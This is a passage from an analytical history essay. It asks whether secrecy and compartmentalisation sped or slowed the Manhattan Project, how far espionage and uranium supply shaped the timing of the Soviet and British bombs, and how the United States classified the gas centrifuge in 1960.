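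Even then he hedged, because the measurements were new and might have been misread. He told Groves that he was winding down the gun's purification programme in a way that would let him restart it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. The designers fixed the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July.

Oppenheimer proposed enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, a method that the project had passed over but Philip Abelson was working on for the Navy. Liquid uranium hexafluoride sits between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules collect near the hot wall and rise. The method could not enrich uranium very far, but Oppenheimer saw that its product could be fed into a plant that used a stronger method. He realised this late because the Army and Navy projects had little contact. If the feed contains 0.9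 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.7, the next plant receives nearly 30 per cent more of it in each kilogram. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build what amounted to twenty-one copies of Abelson's plant. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion to the electromagnetic machines, each taking over where the one before it became inefficient.

Lenfle uses this episode to criticise the standard account of parallel development, in which managers back several rival methods and pick the winner once they know more. Groves had begun that way, and it had failed. The project recovered because its leaders combined methods they had treated as competitors, moved people between them, and added a method they had earlier rejected. Lenfle gives two reasons this was possible. All the separation plants made the same product at different strengths, so one could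 feed the next without a redesign. Noticing this required a view of the whole project, which only Groves, Oppenheimer and a few others had.

Pursuing several methods in parallel still mattered, because the project could combine only methods it had continued to develop. In August 1944 Groves promised one uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. That forecast suggests that uranium alone would have given the United States only one bomb to drop in August 1945; the bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium.

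### Did secrecy help the managers?

According to Gosling's history, the project was also fast because secrecy let managers make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. This explanation concerns secrecy towards Congress and the public, so it could be true even if secrecy towards Germany achieved nothing and secrecy among the project's own scientists did harm.

Congress knew very little about the project. Stine reports that the Secretary of War discouraged curious members from asking questions or visiting sites. One of them was Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts. In 1943 he agreed not to investigate the Hanford works. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about what it would buy.

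A hostile committee could have found plenty to object to. An early estimate had put the cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final bill was about fifteen times that. In early 1944 an inspector at Oak Ridge would have found one plant shut down for repairs and a second, enormous plant waiting for a component that nobody could make.

But to show that secrecy saved time, we would need more evidence, such as a decision that Groves took in secret and could not have taken openly, officials writing that they expected Congress to cut the money, or an equally expensive and troubled project that legislators knew about and delayed. Gosling offers none of these. The nearest wartime comparison, the B-29, is weak evidence against the claim, since its engines caught fire and its costs ran even higher, yet Congress kept funding it. In wartime, legislators rarely refused a weapon that the president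 and the Army both wanted. Gosling himself writes that Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him, which suggests that this support was much of the reason the project kept its funding.

Secrecy also caused delays. Los Alamos bought its supplies through a roundabout system meant to conceal the laboratory, which Gosling blames for frustrating delays. At Oak Ridge, some jobs had to wait for workers with special clearances. It is plausible, but not demonstrated, that freedom from Congress outweighed these problems, particularly in the bad months of 1944.

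### Crash programmes with less to hide

Other American crash programmes were less secretive. OSRD sponsored two of them, which removes at least one difference from the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The sums and times below are approximate.

| Programme | Money | Time | Hidden from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | Three years from Army takeover to use | Its existence: from the public, most of Congress and the enemy. Its purpose: from most of its workers |
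| MIT radar laboratory | $100 million for the laboratory, far more for the equipment | Two months to a first working set, about two years to wide use | Designs: from the enemy and the public, but not from Britain |
| Penicillin | Tens of millions, much of it from companies | Three years from the first American work to mass supply | Chemistry and production methods: from the enemy and the public |
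| Apollo | $19.4 billion | Eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing | Very little |
| Operation Warp Speed | Up to $18 billion in 2020 | Seven months from launch to the first authorised vaccine | Contract terms and manufacturing details: from the public and competitors |

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in late 1940, took its name partly as a disguise, and grew to nearly 4,000 people. It started quickly because Britain had decided to share the cavity magnetron, a closely guarded device that generated short radio waves at many times the power of anything the Americans had. A British mission brought the magnetron to the United States that September. Short waves allow a radar set small enough to fit in an aircraft to detect a submarine on the surface.

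Penicillin research was open at first. Howard Florey's group at Oxford published its results on mice in 1940, took the mould to the United States in July 1941 and published its results on patients that August. Britain and America later restricted publication on the drug's chemistry and manufacture. Here too the sponsors pursued competing methods at the same time. Some companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, while chemists worked in secret to synthesise the drug. The tanks succeeded, and American output rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944, in time for the Normandy landings. Nobody found a practical synthesis until 1957. Chemical difficulty explains the failure of synthesis, the more secret half of the programme, much better than secrecy does.

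Apollo is the closest match to the Manhattan Project in relative size. By Stine's figures, each took 0.4 per cent of national output in its peak year, though Apollo took a larger share of the federal budget, 2.2 per cent against 1. Congress debated Apollo's funding every year. NASA also shortened its testing by flying the complete Saturn V rocket on its first launch, instead of proving one stage at a time. The Soviet Union kept its own Moon landing programme secret and denied until the late 1980s that it had existed. Its rocket failed on all four launches, but the programme had also started later, with less money and feuding designers, so secrecy may have had little to do with the result.

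Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, looks most like Groves's method. From May 2020 the government backed six vaccines of three different types and paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown they worked. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence that January, so laboratories around the world could start at once. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. The programme drew on years of earlier research and badly missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, but it was far faster than usual for vaccine development.

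Like Apollo, Warp Speed was fast even though the public knew it existed. Both had a clear goal, a lot of money early on, and a government willing to pay for things that might not work. The Manhattan Project had all three, and they explain its speed at least as well as secrecy does.

It is much harder to say whether the bomb would have been built as quickly if the research had been open. Publishing a vaccine design doesn't help the virus, but publishing a reactor design in 1943 might have helped Germany. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and radar and penicillin were themselves partly secret. The biggest problem with the comparison is that it uses famous successes. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, notes that almost every week someone calls for a new one, for cancer, solar power or something else. People who make these calls seldom mention the crash programmes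 that disappointed.

Stine's report includes the energy technology programme that the United States funded heavily after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that private industry thought too risky. The corporation was public, and it ended in 1986 after oil prices fell, environmental objections mounted and the Reagan administration withheld its support. Gosling thinks secrecy spared Groves this kind of political interference. If the corporation had been secret, its managers might well have kept building for several more years, leaving the country with more plants making fuel that was too expensive to sell.

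## Did compartmentalisation slow the people inside?

Keeping Congress uninformed may have saved the Manhattan Project some time, but it is less clear that limiting what the project's own workers knew did the same. Scientists complained about this compartmentalisation more than about any other security measure.

Compartmentalisation began before Groves took charge. When Bush's National Defense Research Committee took over the uranium work in June 1940, it adopted the armed forces' security rules, which required strict compartmentalisation. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history, the civilian administrators applied it mainly to research organisations, and the Army then extended it to almost everything. Engineers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that one set of drawings revealed little about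 the whole. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble an item in the same place. Officials gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false explanation of the process.

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". His rule was that people should learn whatever their work required "and nothing else". Under this rule, an army officer or a member of Congress had no right to information merely because of his position. Groves wanted to limit what any one person could give away, but he also thought the rule made the project more efficient. He wrote that it made people "stick to their knitting" and reminded them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity.

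Compartmentalisation can hinder an invention that depends on facts from different parts of a project. Suppose there are ten compartments of equal size, and an invention requires someone to combine two facts, each equally likely to be in any of them. A spy in one compartment sees only a tenth of the secrets, as intended. But the chance that both facts are in the same compartment is also one in ten, and for three facts it is one in a hundred. A manager can improve these odds by keeping related facts together, provided he knows in advance which facts are related.

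Groves allowed exceptions, usually through written agreements. In June 1943 he met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to settle what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The agreement covered only information that would help the work at both sites, and it named the people who could exchange it. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the terms might be too strict. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining that compartmentalisation meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

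Such complaints show that the rule was unpopular. To show that it also slowed the project, we need cases where work was delayed because someone lacked a fact.

### Szilard's eighteen months

On 10 December 1945 Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Leviero added in his newspaper report of the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, that the delay had prevented the bomb's use against Germany. When a senator pressed him on the length of the delay, Szilard replied that the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

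Leo Szilard's argument concerned 1940 and 1941. At Columbia, he and Fermi were measuring how uranium splits, while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating its isotopes. From the autumn of 1940, administrators forbade the groups to exchange views freely. Nobody at Columbia combined the two lines of work and realised that separated uranium-235 would make a lightweight bomb. In Britain, Frisch, Peierls and Franz Simon could discuss both subjects, and they reached that conclusion. The British government told Washington this in the middle of 1941.

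Szilard had made the same argument in February 1944, in notes for a meeting with Bush (Szilard (1944), *Proposed Conversation with Bush*). Nobody knew then whether the project would succeed, so he was not relying on hindsight. The ban on discussion plausibly caused some delay, but the figure of eighteen months is harder to defend.

The gap between the autumn of 1940 and the middle of 1941 is only about nine months, so an earlier start would have had to speed up the later work as well to save eighteen months by the end of the project. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation in March 1940, when the Columbia physicists could still talk freely to Urey, but nobody at Columbia did the same calculation then. Szilard also complains in his notes that the work was short of money until December 1941, so the government might have been slow to act on the idea even if Columbia had supplied it.

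There is a reply to the point about money. The British estimate was what persuaded Bush to strengthen the programme in 1941, so the same conclusion reached in New York a year earlier might have brought the money sooner. A delay of several months is therefore easy to believe. But it would count against the civilian committee's rules of 1940, since Groves took over only in September 1942. (An Associated Press report of the hearing had Szilard blaming Army officers.)

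Some of the other grievances in the notes are not really about secrecy. Szilard wrote that competent scientists often recognised a mistake four to eight months before officials did. One of his examples is the Army's choice of the engineering firm Stone and Webster to help build the plutonium plant in the summer of 1942. Scientists who knew the firm's staff thought it could not do the job, and officials took four months to agree. Those scientists had the relevant information but no authority to act on it.

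Szilard also gave the gaseous diffusion plant and the reactors then under construction roughly even chances of working, and both worked. His doubts about the diffusion plant rested partly on hearsay ("it is said that" nobody had tested the method on the actual gas), as one would expect from a critic who was not allowed to see the plant's data. Compartmentalisation made the project harder to criticise well, and that may have been one of its larger drawbacks.

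### The Navy's thermal diffusion

Thermal diffusion, the method that Oppenheimer rescued in 1944, is a clearer example of lost time. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a US Department of Energy history page, reports that Roosevelt wanted the Army to run the bomb programme, with the Navy excluded from its deliberations. The Navy's own uranium research aimed mainly at powering submarines. A history from the Naval Submarine League describes that research as isolated from the Army project and competing with it, and says Ross Gunn, the physicist in charge, struggled to get supplies from the Army. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944.

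However, the leaders of the bomb project had known about thermal diffusion for years. By Gosling's account, Bush and Conant received reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942 and concluded that the method would take too long to contribute much. A review in early 1943 found that it should not replace gaseous diffusion. These conclusions were reasonable for a method expected to do all the enrichment. In 1944 Oppenheimer proposed using it only for the first stage and passing the product on to another plant.

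Groves came to agree that neglecting thermal diffusion had been a bad mistake. He testified in 1954 that the failure to consider it as part of the process as a whole was one of the things he regretted most. In his memoir he wrote that if he had appreciated its possibilities, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger and better plant, which would have made an appreciable difference to uranium-235 production in June and July 1945.

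An appreciable difference to two months' production sounds like a saving of weeks, perhaps a month or two, and only for the uranium bomb. The plutonium bomb depended on the implosion work, which more enriched uranium would not have helped. The delay was also partly due to rivalry between the services and a lack of imagination among people who had seen the reports. But if Abelson had been able to talk regularly with the designers of the other plants, someone would probably have thought of combining the methods before the spring of 1944.

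### Two stories from Feynman

Richard Feynman, later a Nobel laureate, joined the project as a graduate student. Three decades later, in his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, he told two stories about people who did their jobs better once they knew what their work was for.

Workers at the Oak Ridge plants handled and stored enriched uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, so uranium dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction in far smaller amounts than a bomb requires. The Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit and argued that the workers could not follow safety rules reliably unless they understood the reasons for them. Los Alamos later sent Richard Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers changed their plans.

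Nobody seems to have lost much time over this, because the explanation came before any accident. But an accidental chain reaction could have killed workers and shut part of a plant that the whole uranium programme depended on. The rule had exposed the project to a risk of delay that its managers did not know about.

At Los Alamos, a group of young soldiers with technical training calculated how an implosion would behave by feeding decks of cards through a series of IBM punched-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took charge of the group, Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain what the work was for. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and it then solved nine in three months.

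The soldiers' output rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three a month. Feynman said they began to improve the procedure themselves and worked at night without supervision.

Part of the gain came from working on several problems at once. While one deck of cards was in one machine, the group ran a second or third deck through the others. Los Alamos National Laboratory says a single calculation took three months before Feynman's improvements and under three weeks afterwards, so each became a little over four times as fast. At three weeks each, nine calculations would take twenty-seven weeks if done one after another. To finish them in three months, or about thirteen weeks, the group must have had about two under way at a time. The fourfold gain in speed and the doubling from overlap together roughly account for the factor of nine.

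It is unclear how much of either gain came from knowing the purpose. A clever operator could have thought of overlapping the decks without knowing about the bomb. The group also had a new manager in Feynman, who said that his predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he neglected the work. The soldiers had nine months' more practice, and getting a new method to work had presumably slowed the first problems. The laboratory needed implosion results more urgently after it abandoned the plutonium gun. The later problems may also have been easier, and Feynman may have embellished the story over the years.

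If all these other changes together multiplied the group's output by four and a half, telling the soldiers the purpose of their work would still have doubled it. That took one lecture to a small group who already lived under guard. It would be hard to find an easier way to speed up the project, even if the true effect was much smaller than Feynman thought.

### The case for Groves

These cases come mostly from scientists, who disliked Groves and wrote a lot. The historian Stanley Goldberg was more sympathetic to him. Goldberg's 1995 article on compartmentalisation stressed how many people besides scientists the bomb depended on. He had started with the usual view of Groves, and Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, quotes him as having believed that Groves was a "bumbling redneck who was just worried about procedure". After working through the archives, Goldberg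 decided that Groves "was a genius at putting large organizations together", who divided an enormous task into manageable pieces and reassembled them.

If the work is divided well, most people lose nothing by seeing only their own part. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge did not need to know about implosion, and neither did most of the other 130,000 people on the payroll. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, describes how Groves toured the laboratories in 1942 and found little discipline and what he considered inadequate security. Nobody there had a realistic idea of how much construction the project would need. Within about three months Groves had committed more than half a billion dollars and got the main plants under way, the kind of decision that academic habits had not produced.

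Groves was willing to put speed ahead of secrecy. In July 1943 he ordered security officers to clear Oppenheimer, despite their suspicions about his communist associations, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves later explained that in all such decisions "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

This is a good defence of Groves as a manager but a weaker defence of his rule. A brilliant organiser can still have a rule that slows him down, and the benefits Goldberg describes come largely from dividing the work, which a manager can do without forbidding people to discuss it. The defence also fits factories much better than laboratories, where it is harder to predict what someone will need to know.

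Groves's claim that scientists did better when they stuck to their knitting has at least one counterexample. In the autumn of 1942 he pressed the Chicago laboratory to concentrate on using helium to cool its reactors. In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he explained that "we had to get our teeth into something". Szilard recorded that a September directive told the scientists to drop any cooling system that could not produce usable plutonium by the spring of 1944. Eugene Wigner kept working on water cooling anyway, with one engineer's help. In February 1943 DuPont chose water, based on his group's design. According to Szilard, that design was available only because the scientists had disobeyed the directive.

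Some scientists eventually conceded that Groves had been partly right. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and that "we have to admit that they had to be". He also called the project's wasted talent and lost time a "stiff price", as the National Counterintelligence Center records.

### Open discussion inside a fence

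The Army, by contrast, put the Los Alamos laboratory on a remote mesa, with one fence around the technical area and another around the town, and censors read the mail. Feynman recalled that the censors once removed a shopping list from his wife's letter because it looked like a code. The list included litharge and glycerine, which she wanted for mending a box.

Scientists at Los Alamos could talk to each other about their work. When Feynman arrived, the physicist Robert Serber told the newcomers everything the theorists had worked out about the bomb so far. Oppenheimer later held a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff. The historian David Kaiser says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer set it up over the objections of Groves and other military leaders.

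Ben Diven, a veteran of the project, recalled that every staff member could attend the meetings, probably several hundred people, and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss anything. Group leaders explained what they were working on and where they were stuck. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, remembered them ending with a request for help with their main problems. Diven said that quite often a useful idea came from someone who had not been involved in the work.

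Feynman had seen something similar in early 1943, when his Princeton group sent him round the Chicago laboratory to learn about each team's problem. One team had been stuck for three months. He suggested a different method, and they had the answer in half an hour. People are more likely to retell stories like this when the visitor's idea worked, but they do show the kind of outside help a compartmentalised laboratory gives up.

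Scientists who are free to talk to each other do not always do so. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed for the same National Museum of Nuclear Science & History programme, describes the German effort as many small teams with no central committee. American physicists worked closely with chemists, who helped them deal with impurities such as boron in graphite, but German physicists generally did not. Germany had its own report on boron in carbon, but it did little good. Besides allowing scientists to talk, the colloquium gave them a regular occasion to hear about each other's problems.

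Of the ten compartments, Oppenheimer merged those whose facts were most likely to be needed together and left the factories separate. Groves could tolerate this partly because the laboratory was isolated. Sharing still had limits, since the agreement with Chicago remained in force and the colloquium was open only to people with a certain level of training. Feynman needed special permission to tell the soldiers at the card machines what they were calculating, even though they lived inside the same fence. Their work improved once they knew, which suggests that the laboratory had set the threshold for access too high.

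In *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, a case study of the Manhattan Project, the management scholar Borpujari (2021) calls such intermediate arrangements "open secrecy", which means deliberately revealing something related to a secret. An organisation may reveal that it is hiding something, tell people something about the secret, or share part of its content. For instance, a manager might tell a worker that her job is secret, that it could shorten the war, or how one step of the process works. Borpujari argues that people who know this much are partly included in the group, so a project can gain much of the cooperation that comes from openness while still protecting what matters most.

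That seems a fair description of much of what happened, and it fits the soldiers' enthusiasm once they knew what the numbers were for. It is weaker as an explanation of success, because Borpujari chose the Manhattan Project for its extreme secrecy and set out to explain how it managed that secrecy successfully. There is also no second Los Alamos with stricter or looser rules to compare it with.

The claim that secrecy was managed successfully is also open to question. Free discussion gave dishonest colleagues the same wide view of the project as honest ones, and the spies who helped the Soviet Union most were among the people working on it.

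## Did secrecy keep rivals from catching up?

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. It was almost identical to the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico four years earlier, because Soviet spies had stolen the design. American secrecy had failed to prevent a Soviet bomb, but it may still have delayed one, and delay is all a government can hope for if its rivals are likely to succeed eventually. To judge how long secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb, we have to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of missing uranium and factories.

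### What the spies passed on

Moscow's first reports on the bomb came from Britain. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on the MAUD report, the British study that had convinced Vannevar Bush that a bomb was practical. Britain remained Moscow's main source for a couple of years, the historian John Earl Haynes says in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

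The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and communist who had fled Germany for Britain. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* records that he offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In 1944 he joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos with a group of British scientists, and in June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, had approached the Soviets in November 1944 with information on implosion. David Greenglass, an army machinist who worked on implosion parts, also passed on what he knew. None of the three knew that the others were spying.

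The reports were more useful because they came from independent sources and the Soviets could compare them. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, suspected that the early material from Britain was a trap to make the Soviet Union waste its resources.

Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, first saw the intelligence in late 1942. He wrote that it allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem" (quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb*, 1995). He could not tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and left them to do the research, which earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, knew about Fuchs's description of the bomb. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of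 Books, his team still checked everything in it because they could not be sure it was reliable. Soviet designers therefore learned from the spies what to try, but still had to do much of the work of showing that it would succeed.

Soviet physicists were well able to do that work. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian, who interviewed several of them, describes how Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated in 1941 that about ten kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. They had no stolen documents and started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal, which he and Otto Frisch had also used to reach a similar conclusion in Britain.

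### How much time the spying saved

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years (Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). OSTI's history estimates that all the spying together sped it up by 12 to 18 months or more. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that intelligence sped it up by roughly one and a half to three years.

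These are informed guesses, but we can roughly check them. Fuchs told the Soviets that reactor plutonium was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. Los Alamos had learned this from its first reactor plutonium, and then needed another year before it could test an implosion bomb. The first Soviet production reactor started in June 1948. Without the warning, Soviet designers might have kept planning a plutonium gun until about then, and would have had to start work on implosion at a time when, in reality, they had nearly finished it.

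On this reasoning, that one fact saved about a year. The saving could have been smaller, because tiny samples from a small experimental reactor, running in Moscow since December 1946, might have revealed the problem earlier. It could also have been larger, because Los Alamos had more physicists and better equipment.

### What spying could not supply

Kurchatov originally promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947. He had the American design in 1945 but did not have a bomb until 1949, mainly because he had no plutonium.

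In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. Groves had used a secret Anglo-American trust to buy up uranium abroad. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply. American troops also removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from the part of Germany that the Soviet Union was about to occupy, and Groves had a German uranium plant bombed before Soviet forces could reach it.

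They missed about a hundred tons of ore hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton and another physicist found it in 1945 and shipped it home. Kurchatov reportedly said that it saved a year in building the experimental reactor. If he was right, the ore saved about as much time as all the spying did by the lower estimates, although it may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year.

The Soviet Union eventually found large deposits in East Germany and more in its own territory, but the ore was poor. Steury writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best American supplies contained 50 per cent or more. Mining it took enormous numbers of people, many of them prisoners. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show over 600,000 people in the Soviet programme. About half of them were mining or prospecting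 for uranium, with about 200,000 mining in Eastern Europe and over 100,000 mining or prospecting at home.

The plants were slow too. The production reactor broke down and stopped for repairs, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if the enriched uranium had been ready before the plutonium, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb, and the stolen implosion design would have mattered much less.

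### What the Americans expected

American officials tried to predict when their monopoly would end. Gordin and Steury have collected many of the forecasts.

| Forecaster | When | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | Within about ten years |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was completely secret |
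| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Almost all forecasters expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and the CIA repeated its forecast five days before the test. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates, and that the earlier predictions were more accurate. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who knew as much about the bomb as anyone, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come". He later called this a bad guess.

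Part of the explanation is that Groves knew about the uranium trust and most outsiders did not. He was also right about what would slow the Soviets down. Gordin thinks Groves made the mistake of judging what a ruined economy could do under normal conditions, when Stalin was prepared to deprive the rest of the economy of resources and use forced labour. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were, but they too underestimated how fast the industrial effort would move.

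The CIA's analysts made a related mistake when they estimated Soviet uranium reserves from pre-war geological surveys and treated the result as a ceiling. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was shipping thirty tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month. The United States then made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to produce up to sixty tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that this conflicted with their estimate but trusted the surveys, and uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

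Groves told the House of Representatives in October 1945 that another country would need between five and twenty years to catch up, depending partly on how far it "threw security to the winds". A month later he estimated fifteen to twenty years, assuming that the country worked in complete secrecy. He evidently believed that their own secrecy would slow the Soviets down, though he had imposed a strict need-to-know rule on his own project and argued that it made the work more efficient.

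### Britain after 1946

Britain was an ally that already had much of the knowledge, and its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue the collaboration after the war, but the American Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended it. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

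Britain took five years and nine months to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, while the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme to its first test. Both countries had help from Fuchs, who returned to Britain in 1946 to work on its atomic programme and continued to send information to Moscow until his arrest in 1950.

After the cut-off, William Penney, who led the British design work, and his colleagues could still use what they had learned at Los Alamos. The cut-off hurt production more. Americans had kept the British largely away from the plutonium works at Hanford, so British engineers had to work out much of the reactor design and chemistry themselves. Continued access would surely have saved them some time, perhaps a year or two. But Britain also did not decide to build a bomb until seventeen months after Hiroshima, and it was short of money and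 building materials. The Soviet Union was much poorer but gave the bomb priority over almost everything else.

The American refusal to keep sharing nuclear research may even have encouraged Britain to build a bomb, because ministers who could no longer rely on American help had a stronger reason to want their own weapon. If the United States had kept sharing, it might have had more influence over what Britain built.

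Obtaining material remained a problem for Britain. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Britain's plant for highly enriched uranium came into operation only between 1954 and 1957. Designers of hydrogen bombs preferred this uranium for the trigger, but because of the delay the British developed a plutonium trigger, which they tested in 1957. SIPRI concludes that strict American secrecy failed to stop either the Soviet Union or Britain. That is true, but secrecy could still have delayed each country by a year or two.

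### The gas centrifuge

In 1960 the United States again tried to keep a technology secret, this time the gas centrifuge, which many countries might want. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes how the United States gave up its early lead in centrifuges during the Manhattan Project and later decided that they could not compete with gaseous diffusion, a view it held until American spies learned of important Soviet progress.

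Some of that progress came from prisoners. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, was in a Soviet detention camp until the summer of 1946, when the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne had him moved to a research institute at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that Zippe ran the experimental work on rotors there under the physicist Max Steenbeck. Their machine's rotor stood on a thin needle and magnets held its top steady, so it had little friction and needed no heavy bearings.

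In an ideal centrifuge, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 differs between the centre of the spinning tube and its wall by a factor of e^(Δ*m* × *v*² / 2*RT*), where Δ*m* is the difference in mass between the two kinds of molecule, *v* is the wall's speed, *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. At 350 metres a second and room temperature, the factor is about 1.08. At that rate, enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 would take fewer than a hundred centrifuge stages, compared with more than 1,600 passes through diffusion barriers. Engineers can multiply this effect by making the gas circulate up and down the tube.

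Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so a plant needs many of them, but the plant is still small. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The Oak Ridge plant covered forty-four acres and employed up to 12,000 people. The centrifuge plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

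The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he found that Western centrifuge work was behind his own. He rebuilt his centrifuge at the University of Virginia with American government money and described it in an unclassified report in 1960. In letters summarised by the Wilson Center, Atomic Energy Commission officials argued that the design had to be classified, and warned in February 1960 that the method could put enriched uranium within reach of 20 to 30 foreign countries. The United States classified the work that year and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

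The secrecy came only after Zippe's report was in circulation. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which the American company Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges in about five years. A country with limited industry, such as Brazil, would need about six and a half years to build a weapon.

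Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state can now build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials. According to LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities had no outside assistance. Kemp told MIT News that technology had once been a barrier, but one that slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary machine tools and engineering education had improved enough for states to build centrifuges, though the centrifuges themselves had become no simpler.

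Some well-known programmes did rely on foreign designs or help. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them to build the plant that fuelled Pakistan's first bomb. Iraq's programme began in 1987 and floundered until German engineers helped. Several of the states that have succeeded alone had strong industries, so the claim about "nearly any state" extrapolates beyond the countries that have tried. Kemp also accepts that export controls slow a programme and limit the quality of its machines.

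Libya bought centrifuge designs and components from Khan's network but lacked people who could make the machines run. It had still not built a working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

Secrecy probably delayed a few determined states by some years, but the 1960 decision does not fully explain the long gap before Pakistan enriched uranium for weapons. Most countries that developed centrifuges never built a bomb, including Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which could have done so. Some wanted fuel for power stations, and some had allies or treaties that made a bomb unattractive. Secrecy cannot explain why these countries never tried, so Kemp recommends paying more attention to what makes states want weapons.

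### What a rival still needs to learn

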